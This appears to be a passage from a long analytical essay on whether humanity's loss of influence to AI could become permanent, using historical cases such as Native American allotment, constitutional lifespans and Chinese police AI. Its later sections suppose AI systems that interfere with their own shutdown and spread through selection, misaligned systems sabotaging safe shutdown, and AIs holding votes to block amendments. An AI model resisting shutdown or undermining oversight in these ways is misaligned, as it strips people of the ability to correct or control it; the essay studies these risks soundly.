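Officials could also redefine the law's terms without asking Congress. They ended a trust by issuing a "fee patent", a full title that allowed the owner to sell or mortgage the land and the state to tax it. In 1908 the Indian Office, which ran federal tribal policy, found that 60% of the people with these patents had lost their land, and it became stricter for a while. But Cato Sells, who became commissioner in 1913, greatly widened the meaning of "competent". According to EBSCO's *Forced patenting*, all adults of half or less Indigenous ancestry and all students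 aged 21 or over with diplomas from government schools automatically counted as competent under his policy.

McMillen (2025), in *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, reports that the office issued more than 32,000 fee patents between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres, and that it issued about 10,000 of them without the recipients' consent. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that she hadn't wanted her patent, which made her tax-free land taxable. She had no money for the tax and had other debts, so she sold the land.

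Inflation can erode the value of a promise even when the promise is kept. In a treaty of 1794, the United States promised the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, $4,500 worth of goods every year forever. The government still sends them cloth, but prices have risen more than twentyfold, so the payment has lost about 95% of its value. An income fixed at $20,000 would lose about half its value in 23 years if prices rose by 3% a year. Linking the income to average prices would help, but land prices could still rise faster.

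A right is also worth little if people can't get anyone to enforce it. From 1916 three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their patents and wouldn't pay the tax. In 1923 a federal appeals court largely agreed with them that freedom from tax was a property right that the government couldn't remove without their consent. But McMillen explains that the Indian Office then required other owners to prove they hadn't consented. It treated anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land as having given up the right, and most of them had done so.

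Rules meant to keep people in charge of AI could lapse in a similar way. Mowshowitz doubts that a law requiring human oversight of important decisions would achieve much if the overseers didn't understand the decisions and knew they would probably lose their jobs for slowing things down. An AI system barred from owning property might also pay a person to hold property for it. Duvenaud expects politicians to keep promising human oversight and failing to deliver it, because their governments have to compete with others.

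Finally, a cut to legal protections can be much easier to make than to undo. In 1934 Congress ended allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. By then, as the Minneapolis Fed describes, reservations had become a checkerboard of Native and non-Native land. To return a family's farm, the government would have had to buy it or take it from the new owner.

How quickly people can restore a lost protection matters as much as how likely it is to fail. Suppose a protection has a 1% chance of failing each year. If people have a 10% chance each year of restoring it after it fails, it will be in force about 91% of the time in the long run. If their chance is only 0.1%, it will be in force about 9% of the time. Even a short gap could be fatal if people depended on the protection for food.

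### What allotment is evidence of

Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, an average loss of 2.2% a year. At 100 times the speed, the same loss would take less than six months. However, most of the loss was not gradual erosion. The Foundation attributes 60 million acres to the government's acquisition of "surplus" land, which the 1887 Act allowed from the start, and 27 million to the later laws. Without the surplus land, the average loss was about 0.9% a year.

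The landowners were in some ways like people without power in an AI economy. They were a small minority, and neither the government nor the settlers depended on their work. Many couldn't vote before 1924, when Congress made all Native Americans citizens. They could still farm, petition, hire lawyers and refuse to pay tax, and without their resistance the 1923 case would not have reached court. This saved some plots but didn't stop the wider loss of land.

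One weakness of the comparison is that many supporters of allotment wanted from the beginning to open the land to settlers, railways and mines, so people who stood to gain from the trust's failure helped create it. Allotment is good evidence of how officials can take apart a protection when others want what it protects, but weaker evidence about protections that sympathetic people write while the beneficiaries still have power.

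### How long constitutions last

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new national constitutions between 1789 and 2006. They estimate that half end within 18 years and only 19% last 50 years. The average lifespan was 21 years up to the First World War and 12 years afterwards, though Elkins and colleagues warn that the two periods also differ in other ways.

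These estimates imply that a constitution's average risk of ending is about 3.8% a year for the first 18 years and 3.0% for the next 32, so the risk falls only slowly with age. Elkins and colleagues describe this decline with a Weibull curve, a standard formula for risks that rise or fall steadily with age. A Weibull curve that fits both estimates gives a constitution a 5% chance of reaching 100 years and a 0.4% chance of reaching 200. The yearly risk on this curve keeps falling, but so slowly that the chance of lasting forever is zero.

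The exact yearly risk that a constitution will end is uncertain. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. A passage from the book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) puts the yearly risk at 27 per 1,000 at its peak, around age 15, and about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These figures are inconsistent, because a risk that never exceeded 27 per 1,000 would leave at least 59% of constitutions in force after 19 years. The decline with age appears in both works, so it is more reliable than the level.

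Replacing a constitution doesn't always take away people's rights, since the new one often keeps much of the old. People can also lose a right that their constitution still guarantees. From 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment barred American states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Southern states still used literacy tests, poll taxes and violence to keep most Black citizens from voting for much of the following century, even though the amendment remained in force.

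Elkins and colleagues think the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows. Whether the leader tries to take that power depends partly on whether others can punish the attempt. In most of the countries they studied, people could strike, refuse orders or join a revolt, and governments needed their work and taxes. Half of the constitutions still failed within two decades. People without these ways to resist would have to rely on others to punish violations, such as AI systems with their own interest in upholding the law.

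Constitutions also last longer if they are easy to amend. Elkins and colleagues estimate that one with an easy amendment process has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one with a difficult process. But an easy process could also let those with power keep the constitution while removing its protections for powerless people.

The Dutch king lost his power in roughly this way. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *The Netherlands Constitution*, find that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have lasted over a century. The Dutch one, from 1815, is among the three oldest. It originally gave the king independent power to make laws. A reform in 1848 changed 114 provisions, and parliament, ministers and courts made other changes without amending the text. The king is now a figurehead, though the same constitution is still in force.

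### Protections that have lasted

Some arrangements have supported people with little power for centuries. In the 1130s Henry of Blois, the bishop of Winchester, founded the Hospital of St Cross to house thirteen poor men. It still houses about 25 elderly men, who don't have to work for their keep. If it had faced a 1% chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 7,700.

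St Cross may have been unusually safe, or it may just have been lucky to survive. Many similar hospitals closed when Henry VIII and Edward VI seized church property. St Cross also nearly failed its residents in the 19th century, when its master, the Earl of Guilford, kept much of the income for himself. Outsiders exposed him, and in 1853 a court ruled against him. The residents could do little on their own, but other people took up their cause and the courts were willing to hear it.

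Native American trust land has also been more secure since 1934. The government now holds more than 50 million acres in trust, slightly more than was left when allotment ended. In the 1950s and 1960s Congress stopped recognising more than a hundred tribes and ended the trust on over a million acres, but it later restored recognition to many of those tribes. Native Americans are still a small minority, but they now have votes, lawyers and tribal governments, and a better chance of regaining protections they lose.

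People can keep the title to land without benefiting from it. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* describes a lasting disparity in farming on reservations, where non-Natives controlled 86% of the harvested cropland and 72% of the livestock. A disempowered population could likewise remain the legal owner of its property while others earned most of the income from it.

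### Could the risk keep falling?

An optimist can reply that institutions become less likely to fail as they age, because people get used to a rule, plan around it and object when anyone breaks it. Companies seem to follow a similar pattern. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) notes that researchers have found older firms less likely to fail. If protections were still new when people lost their influence, the early failure rate might greatly overstate the long-run danger.

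But the average risk in a group can fall even if none of its members gets safer. Suppose half of a group of laws have a fixed 10% chance of failing each year and the other half have a fixed 0.1% chance. The average risk is about 5% in the first year. After 50 years nearly all the weak laws have failed, and the average risk among the survivors is about 0.15% a year. A surviving law is probably one of the strong ones, which is good news for anyone living under it, but its yearly risk stays constant, so it will eventually fail.

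Automation could make enforcement more reliable. An automated system could pay everyone's income on time without waiting for a yearly vote, and check every land sale for fraud. It might have caught the clerk and the superintendent at the Otoe Agency who, according to McMillen, conspired with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply for fee patents. It would have helped less against Sells, because a system that faithfully applied his definition of "competent" would have issued the patents faster.

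An automated enforcer would also need updates as the world changed. If it could never change, people might find ways around its rules, but each update could introduce an error or a deliberate loophole. Eubanks argues that a single intelligent system trying to last forever has trouble if it can modify itself, and links this to the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no general method can solve: determining whether any given program will eventually stop. The enforcer might still be able to check many particular updates, so the risk from each one needn't be large, but it would have to keep shrinking for the protections to last indefinitely.

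Suppose a system of legal protections had a 1% chance of failing in its first year, and that chance halved every year after. The system would then have about a 98% chance of lasting for ever. If somebody also had the authority to switch it off, and a constant 0.01% chance of doing so each year, its chance of surviving 10,000 years would drop to about 36%. Taking away that authority would remove this added risk, but it would also leave nobody able to correct a mistake in the rules.

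## Whether attempts to regain control would be suppressed

People who had lost their influence, or saw that they were losing it, might try to regain it by voting, striking, suing or rebelling. They could fail because they acted too late or because of suppression, which is action by a state or by AI-run institutions to stop people from regaining influence.

### Would people react in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would have a better chance of responding to a gradual loss of influence than to a sudden one. By the time they noticed an AI takeover, or a coup carried out with AI, it might be too late, and whoever was seizing power would be working to defeat them. If they lost influence over many years, they could study the problem as it developed, with help from much more capable AI than today's. The paper suggests leaving most of the work until then.

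Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He finds that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, which reinforces a process, and no negative feedback, which slows it down. For example, layoffs leave workers with less bargaining power, which makes the next layoffs easier. But layoffs could also drive workers to join unions or elect a government that taxed automation, which would be negative feedback. Jedlička thinks that leaving out such responses portrays people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolution, but in his view only in passing, because they assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold it off.

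He also expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it happens. If enough of them organised against machines that could replace them, governments might restrict the technology before anyone had built such machines. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity". It would make the prediction of human obsolescence self-defeating.

His historical examples show that people resist, but not that they win. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their trade. The government sent thousands of soldiers, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged more than a dozen men. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. The authorities hanged 19 people and shipped hundreds more to Australia, though many farmers were slow to bring the machines back.

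Recent resistance has been milder. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. The writers stopped work for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. Studios gave way because they couldn't yet make their programmes without writers. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

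Governments have also responded to public pressure. In 2026, New York and Texas halted many new data-centre projects, which is negative feedback of the kind Jedlička describes. But the Texas order was about electricity and water, and officials might be much slower to act on a loss of influence, which people would notice less directly than a higher electricity bill.

Even a clear warning may not be enough for people to regain control. Duvenaud points out that everyone can see a world war coming and still add to the danger by trying to prevent it. People may also prefer not to know about the risks of AI. In the critic's own strongest case for gradual disempowerment, most people choose AI systems that play down the risks, and they ignore careful studies showing that these systems mislead them. Jedlička expects AI to gain human defenders, such as employees and suppliers of AI companies, who would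 have money and political connections to use against a resistance movement.

A slow loss of influence helps only if people can still act once they understand what is happening. A process that takes twenty years would help little if strikes stopped working in the fifth year and nobody was alarmed until the tenth.

### Why a state might restrict people's freedoms

Duvenaud argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that automation would give states a stronger motive to restrict people's freedoms and fewer reasons not to. People who lived on state payments could get richer mainly by campaigning for more, so many of them might become full-time activists. States can tolerate protests that block roads partly because most protesters have jobs to go back to. Duvenaud thinks a state would collapse if 30% or 40% of its people had nothing else to do and it let them all protest as effectively as they can now.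 He expects any party in office to face the same pressure.

The state would also lose a practical reason to leave people alone if it no longer needed their labor. Workers must be able to travel and meet without asking permission, or the economy stops. In an August 2025 interview, Duvenaud said he believes Canada would have kept its COVID lockdowns longer if it hadn't needed people back at work. At the time, the province of New Brunswick had banned walks in the woods because of the fire risk but still allowed industrial work there.

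Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose their political power when they would have more time than ever to make trouble, and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud agreed, and said that their effectiveness as activists would provoke the crackdown.

His answer is consistent because people can have the power to disrupt an institution without the power to withhold something it needs. A nurse who goes on strike withholds work her hospital needs, while an unemployed nurse can only get in the way, for instance by chaining herself to the doors. Either might close the hospital for a day, but the hospital has to bargain with the striker, whereas it can have the unemployed nurse removed.

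Disruptive protest may also become harder. In 2022, Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine requirement blocked streets in Ottawa for about three weeks. The government used emergency powers to clear them, and banks froze some of the protesters' accounts. In 2024, long after the protest had ended, a federal court ruled that the use of those powers had been unreasonable. Duvenaud argues that future protesters won't have big trucks to block streets with.

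People also can't count on AI to help them regain control. Almost everyone agrees that AI systems shouldn't help anybody build a bomb. Duvenaud expects governments to extend such limits to activities that threaten the government itself, such as organising a very effective protest. Officials could then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version.

Wiblin doubted that Britain would become autocratic simply because its people had stopped working, since many of them value democracy for its own sake. Duvenaud agreed that the change would be gradual. He compared Saudi Arabia and Norway, which both have large oil revenues. In Saudi Arabia, many relatives of the royal family hold comfortable make-work jobs, which they are likely to lose if they cause trouble. Norway was already a strong democracy and shares its oil wealth widely. Norway is only a partial test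 of what happens when people stop working, though, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

### When suppression pays

An authority that cares only about its own interests has a reason to suppress a challenge if

*C* < *p* × *L*

Here *C* is the cost of suppression, *p* is the probability that the challenge succeeds if nobody stops it, and *L* is what the authority loses if the challenge succeeds. The cost includes police and soldiers, and the work people don't do while in prison or in hiding. The table uses invented numbers, with *L* fixed at 100.

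| Stage | Cost of enforcement | Cost of lost work | Total cost of suppression | Chance that the challenge succeeds | Expected loss without suppression | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are still needed | 10 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 30 | Tolerate |
| People aren't needed but can still disrupt | 5 | 2 | 7 | 20% | 20 | Suppress |
| People are powerless | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 | Ignore |

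Suppression benefits the authority only in the middle period, when it no longer loses much if people stop working but they can still block roads, cut cables and win elections. This period is likely if machines replace drivers and nurses before anyone has secured the roads and power stations. It might never come if the order were reversed. A state that automated its police first could make its people harmless while it still needed their work, and would then have good reason to keep them healthy.

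Powerless people are less safe than the last row suggests. If automated policing cut the cost of suppression from 1 to 0.2, suppression would be worthwhile again. The authority might also have 100 times as much to lose in an economy 100 times as large, and a 0.5% chance of losing it would then be an expected loss of 50. A state might therefore keep watching people who hadn't threatened it in decades.

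The authority could also make concessions. Suppose in the middle period a generous income for everyone costs 3 and lowers the chance of a successful challenge from 20% to 2%. The authority's total expected cost is then 5, which is less than the 7 for suppression. A rich enough economy could make this easy to afford, and people would be comfortable without any influence.

The authority has little reason to keep this bargain once people are powerless. If people foresee this, they have a reason to act while they still can, which raises *p* and makes suppression more attractive. They might instead accept something harder to withdraw than an income, such as a veto over how the state uses its machines. But a veto would give them a share of power, so the authority may be less willing to grant one than to pay a larger income.

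The model leaves out conscience. Many officials would refuse to imprison peaceful protesters however little they would lose by doing so, and an authority run by such people might never suppress anyone. The model also assumes the authority knows *p*. Rulers and revolutionaries have often misjudged it, so a frightened government might crack down on a movement that had no chance of succeeding.

### Evidence from China

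Chinese local governments have already used AI against unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020 and matched them by place and date with contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition software companies.

Unrest led officials to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, the number of contracts in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Based on the study's summary figures, 18 extra events led to roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it. They also bought more AI after unrest that the researchers could attribute to local weather, so the link probably isn't just due to some places being richer or more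 troubled than others.

Whether police AI reduces unrest is hard to measure. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of it might have more unrest even if it works. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest in places with more and less police AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. AI and surveillance cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

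The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to nearly a half. However, AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, which makes it less likely that the reduction appears only because well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

The study is a limited guide to disempowerment. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and most people in China still do work that the government needs. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

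Even a modest effect on early protesters could matter, because protests often grow as people see others join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third will join once two are, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. But if police remove only the person who would have joined second, nobody else joins the first rioter. Facial recognition can help police find the people who came out first at an earlier protest, although it can't show how many others each person needs to see before joining.

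Software may also replace some of the people who might refuse to use force. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired had desk jobs.

Protest also helped to pay for better tools, speeding up AI in this case, although Jedlička expects protest to slow it down. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

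He accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, perhaps permanently. If each attempt to regain control has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. But if the authority learns from each attempt, so that each is half as likely to work as the one before, the chance of ever succeeding is about 19%, even with unlimited attempts.

### Human rulers and AI-run institutions

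A human ruler who wants to crush a protest still needs other people to do it. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent other soldiers, who killed at least hundreds of people. But a ruler who fears that most officers will refuse may not give the order.

Robot soldiers would remove that fear. They would also make it harder to know who was in charge. Duvenaud notes that if somebody claims on the radio today to be the new president, people can call soldiers they know and ask whether it's true. With a robot army, control might rest with the few people who had administrator access. Intent alignment would offer no protection, because the robots would obey whoever held that access.

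AI-run institutions could suppress people even if no ruler wanted it. For example, a crowd might block a port to demand a vote on how the port's machines are run. The port's security system would follow its instructions to keep the gates open, the bank's software would freeze accounts linked to public disorder, and the protesters' AI assistants would refuse to help plan anything illegal. People would have written these rules with smugglers and terrorists in mind, but together the rules would end the protest. Duvenaud adds that machine-run parts of society might come to treat special provision for humans as "speciesist", or prejudiced against other kinds of being, and make it effectively illegal to campaign for it.

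People can frighten, persuade or outlive a ruler, but the crowd at the port may find nobody with the authority to negotiate. However, people could have written a right to protest into the port's instructions while they still had the power to. An AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might also do so more reliably than a scared young conscript. The people who train the system would have to want it to refuse such orders, and many governments would not want that.

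Suppression might also work in some countries and fail in others. Jedlička thinks AI is unlikely to spread evenly enough for disempowerment to be global. He expects the European Union's social protections to soften the shock, and China's government to keep tighter control over both AI and public debate. If suppression had an 80% chance of success in each of ten countries or blocs, independently of the others, the chance of it succeeding in all ten would be 11%. But the outcomes wouldn't be independent if the countries bought the same surveillance systems, and the growth in Chinese companies' exports of these systems suggests that many could.

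People in a free country might not be able to rescue anyone else, but they could still keep their own influence, so humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

### From suppression to mass death

An authority that only wants to stay in power can usually stop well short of killing everyone. It needs to prevent people from organising, and surveillance, bans and arrests may be enough. Mass killing is riskier while people can still fight, because those who expect to be killed have nothing to lose by resisting.

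Suppression could still kill huge numbers of people. If a city depended on state payments and automated food deliveries, the government could punish a rebellion by cutting off both, without sending soldiers. Residents would have to surrender within weeks or starve. Millions could die if neither side gave in, or if an automated system kept withholding food after the residents had surrendered.

An argument known as "populectomy" predicts deliberate killing on a far larger scale. It assumes that large-scale killing has always required many willing helpers. Those helpers don't want to be killed themselves, so people have generally done better by cooperating with rivals than by eliminating them. Machines could make the helpers unnecessary, and a small group might then kill everyone it regarded as a rival. In this argument, the motives are human and the AI systems only carry out orders.

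This would be the worst crime in history, but it would not be extinction. The survivors would be fully in control, and if 10,000 people survived and their numbers grew by 2% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 690 years. Humanity's potential might be permanently diminished if the killers' descendants kept the world as the killers had wanted it, but that would need a further argument. The populectomy argument also explains how a group could kill most people better than why it would, since a group that no longer needs allies may still have no reason to kill harmless people.

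*Doom argument without ASI or misalignment* suggests that competition between states could motivate a state to kill its own population, because it could then use the resources those people consumed to outgrow its rivals. To prevent this, other countries would have to attack a nuclear power based on a forecast, before it had gained its advantage. It considers such an attack unlikely, and concludes that every state must kill its own people or be overrun by states that do.

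The conclusion depends on how large the advantage is. A state, like a firm, would lose ground to its rivals very slowly if supporting people took 1 or 2% of its output, and quickly if it took 30%. The pressure to cut this support is therefore strongest while the economy is still fairly small, when states are also more likely to need their people. A state that falls behind might still avoid being overrun, since a country with nuclear weapons can deter a much larger one.

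Duvenaud argues that even the worst governments have killed only a fraction of their people, because they needed the rest. He mentions Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population between 1975 and 1979. That regime depended on human labour to grow its rice, so being needed protects people less than he suggests.

The Nazi killing of disabled people is closer to what he fears. From 1939 doctors murdered patients whom the regime's propaganda described as a burden on the nation. Relatives and clergy protested, and in August 1941 Hitler halted the gassing of patients in German institutions, after about 70,000 deaths. Staff went on killing patients less openly, with drugs and starvation, and the total reached at least 200,000. The patients had no power, but the government wanted their families' support during the war. If governments didn't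 need people, the families' anger would matter much less, and the victims would have to rely on someone who controlled the machines refusing to take part.

If human rulers suppressed attempts to regain control, at least the rulers would survive, unless they died in a war or later lost control of their own machines. AI-run institutions could in principle kill everyone, but a system that used force only to keep a port open would have no reason to pursue people who stayed away from the port.

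## What could make the loss of influence permanent

People could fail to regain their influence even if nobody used force against them. To succeed, they would have to understand what they had lost, want it back, be able to act together, and have an effective way to act.

Suppose a town council hands its planning decisions to an AI system. The residents may not realise that they have lost influence, because the council still meets and votes on the system's proposals. They may realise it but not mind, because they like the new parks. They may mind, but each may leave the campaigning to somebody else. Or they may organise and win every seat on the council, but find that nobody in the town can draw up a plan without the system.

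Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions to an AI system doesn't alone make the loss of influence permanent. People may still have the right to overrule the system, another system they could switch to, or institutions that can revise the arrangement.

If people had even a small, constant chance of regaining their influence each year, they would almost certainly succeed eventually. The loss has a real chance of being permanent only if recovery keeps getting less likely. If the chance is 5% in the first year and falls by a tenth of its value each year after that, people have a 60% chance of never recovering. The most dangerous mechanisms are therefore those that make recovery harder the longer people wait.

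People might first lose their understanding of what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues note that rapid growth could hide their loss of influence, because the economy would look healthy on the usual measures. Laws drafted by AI might be so complex that people needed AI to interpret them, and an official might need one AI system to check another's decision. That would be a problem only if the second system was misleading or missed the same errors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will have honest AI advisers. With such advisers, people might understand their position better than most voters do now and still be unable to change it.

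### Skills nobody practises and services nobody can stop

A country can lose a skill just by not training anyone in it. Suppose 10,000 people know how to run its electricity grid without AI, the grid needs at least 4,000 of them, and 250 retire each year. If nobody trains replacements, the country loses the ability to run its own grid after 24 years, without anyone having decided that it should. Institutions can decay in the same way. A union whose members have no jobs can't strike, and a parliament that has approved AI-written budgets for thirty years may have no staff who could write one.

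People can sometimes relearn skills they have lost. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it had left and the records were incomplete, so engineers spent years working out how to make it again. In 2015 the US Navy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, because ships might lose access to GPS. In both cases people still ran the institution, noticed the gap and had the money to fill it. AI could make relearning easier, since a system that can run a power grid could probably teach people how it works. But by then the grid might have become too fast or complicated for people to run.

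Dependence on AI could also make an off switch useless. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) assumes that developers can build AI systems, even very powerful ones, that shut down when asked and don't try to prevent it. It also assumes that these systems roughly do what their users want and generally don't seek power. The post describes eight ways in which people could still lose their influence permanently, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It is an interim summary of a project mentored by Kulveit, Duvenaud and two of their co-authors.

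The loss of influence could become permanent if shutting the AI systems down would do too much harm. If AI runs the water pumps, the hospitals and the food deliveries, switching it off could kill a great many people. GideonF expects those who profit from the arrangement to lobby for laws that deepen the dependence. Some might come to value the arrangement for its own sake and defend it even after it had become much more harmful. A few misaligned AI systems, or people with an interest in the status quo, could also exaggerate the dangers of a shutdown or sabotage efforts to make one safer.

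However, people could take services back from AI gradually. They could train a team to run one district's water supply, put that team in charge, and then move on to the next district. If they took back 5% of services each year, they would finish in 20 years without anyone going thirsty. The risk of mass harm is therefore a much better argument against a sudden shutdown than against a slow one. But governments would have to stick with a slow shutdown through several elections, and services would be more expensive for two decades. People would also have little to bargain with in the meantime, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to cut off their own water.

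### Competition with nobody in charge

A company that took decisions back from its AI systems would probably make worse decisions than its competitors. GideonF argues that owners might therefore keep the right to overrule their AI systems but never dare to use it, or that companies without any human veto might drive the others out of business.

Everyone might still be better off if all the owners took back control together. The table gives invented yearly payoffs for two rival firms.

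| | Firm B takes back control | Firm B leaves AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A takes back control | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Firm A leaves AI in charge | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 2 each |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by leaving AI in charge, whatever the other does, so both do, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither did.

Firms that deal with each other for years can often escape it. If A breaks an agreement to take back control from AI, it gets 5 in the first year, but B then retaliates and A gets only 2 in each later year. After three years A has 9, the same as if it had kept its word, and after that it falls behind. GideonF suggests that the real situation may be closer to a one-time game. A firm that kept its AI in charge while everyone else gave theirs up might outcompete them all, and only then take back control. If a single year's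 lead lets A collect 5 every year from then on, B never gets a chance to retaliate.

Agreements also get harder to keep as the number of firms grows. If each firm independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 36% for 20 firms and less than 1% for 100. An agreement can survive a few cheats if the other firms can identify and penalise them. But AI systems would probably do much of the negotiating, and GideonF notes that their willingness to bargain and take risks might depend mostly on how developers first trained them.

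Governments might be able to force firms to cooperate, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to fix another can move the problem from one to the other. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are protected from losing their wages, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the state also protects them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains more power over what they read and watch. Governments also compete with each other, so they may not want to slow down their most productive firms while a rival country speeds up.

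Competition could produce AI systems that are hard to shut down, even if nobody wants them. GideonF points out that a system may accidentally interfere with its own shutdown while pursuing another goal. Suppose operators shut down 10% of ordinary systems each year but only 5% of those that interfere, and replace them with copies of the systems still running. If the interfering systems start as 1% of the total, they will make up half of it after about 85 years. Regular shutdown tests could prevent this if operators removed the systems that failed.

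### How much control people have now

In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim objected that people can't lose control they never had. He wrote that even in a liberal democracy, most citizens might want a company to turn off a data centre and still have no reliable way to force it to. He thought a critic could reasonably say that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that AI has had little to do with either.

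David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, disagreed about AI's role, at least in the last couple of years. He also thought the trend was older if one included other technologies, such as those used in marketing, that process information about people and help turn money into influence. Manheim replied that the trend was at most a couple of decades old, and the two roughly agreed in the end. Krueger added that he sees gradual disempowerment more as a continuation of historical trends, whereas Duvenaud would stress that things change once people are redundant.

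The difference between Krueger and Duvenaud matters for permanence. If AI continues an old trend, past recoveries are good evidence about future ones. In the 19th and 20th centuries, women and workers without property won the vote, and governments broke up some powerful monopolies. If human redundancy makes this case fundamentally different, those examples are much less reassuring, because the people who won reforms could usually stop work or refuse to fight. Manheim's example also understates what voters can do. A large and determined majority can usually elect a government that will change the law, and the Texas governor used a letter to regulators to stop new data centres from connecting to the grid.

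Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asked which civilisation people were supposed to be influencing. Humans might run their own well-resourced society inside a much larger civilisation of AI systems that they couldn't direct. GideonF defines permanent disempowerment as losing any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation, which seems to include this case. Nesov suggested that a society that controls itself might not be disempowered at all.

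### People who no longer object

Some people might give up the off switch on purpose. GideonF suggests several reasons. Owners might believe that AI systems have moral rights, or be so attached to them that a shutdown would feel like a death. They might think AI would govern better than people. A dictator might trust an AI successor more than any human one. A company director might worry that hackers, or the rest of the board, would use the switch at the wrong moment.

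Parliaments could also give AI systems a legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily. A later parliament could repeal an ordinary law, but this would be harder if AI systems could vote. If a constitutional amendment needed a two-thirds majority and AI systems held 40% of the votes, they could block it even if every human voted for it. Some constitutions also contain "eternity clauses", which no majority can amend. And if developers had responded to the law by building systems without off switches, people might still be unable to shut those systems down after repealing it.

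The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that technology could stop values from changing the way they have many times in history. That could make a loss of influence permanent, because the grandchildren of people who were content to be powerless might otherwise object. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose designers can choose what those systems want. With advanced enough technology, parents might also be able to choose their children's preferences. A government would not need to watch citizens it knew for certain would never rebel. Even without a dictator, people might design the next generation to share their own moral views, including the mistaken ones.

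Adults might also learn to edit their own minds. MacAskill imagines a believer who makes his faith immune to any evidence, and a follower who wants to obey a religious teacher and also wants to keep wanting to. The second desire makes the change hard to undo, because the follower will refuse any treatment that might remove the first. Ordinary persuasion, including by AI, doesn't reliably make beliefs or desires this resistant to change. A person who has come to like being powerless can still change her mind, so cultural change alone makes recovery less likely but doesn't rule it out.

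### Claims that people can make only once

People who wanted their influence back would also need resources, and others might already have claimed them all. On Earth, people could in principle buy land back or redistribute it by law. MacAskill thinks claims in space might be much harder to reverse. If a star system is far easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first can keep it indefinitely, and how star systems are first divided will largely determine who has power from then on.

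This division could come soon after AI starts to improve itself rapidly. MacAskill reports that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A late starter could never catch up, because a craft launched ten years earlier at nearly the speed of light would arrive about ten years earlier.

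The rules for dividing up the stars would matter as much as the timing. If the first to arrive can keep a system, people without spacecraft get nothing. If governments auction the systems, people get roughly their share of the world's wealth. If that share started at 100% and halved each time the economy doubled, an auction after three doublings would give people 12.5% of the stars, and one after ten would give them about 0.1%. That is still about 100 million stars in the Milky Way alone, but such a small share would give people very little influence. Equal shares for everyone would be safer, at least if people couldn't sell them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, so governments could still agree on a rule before anyone reached other stars.

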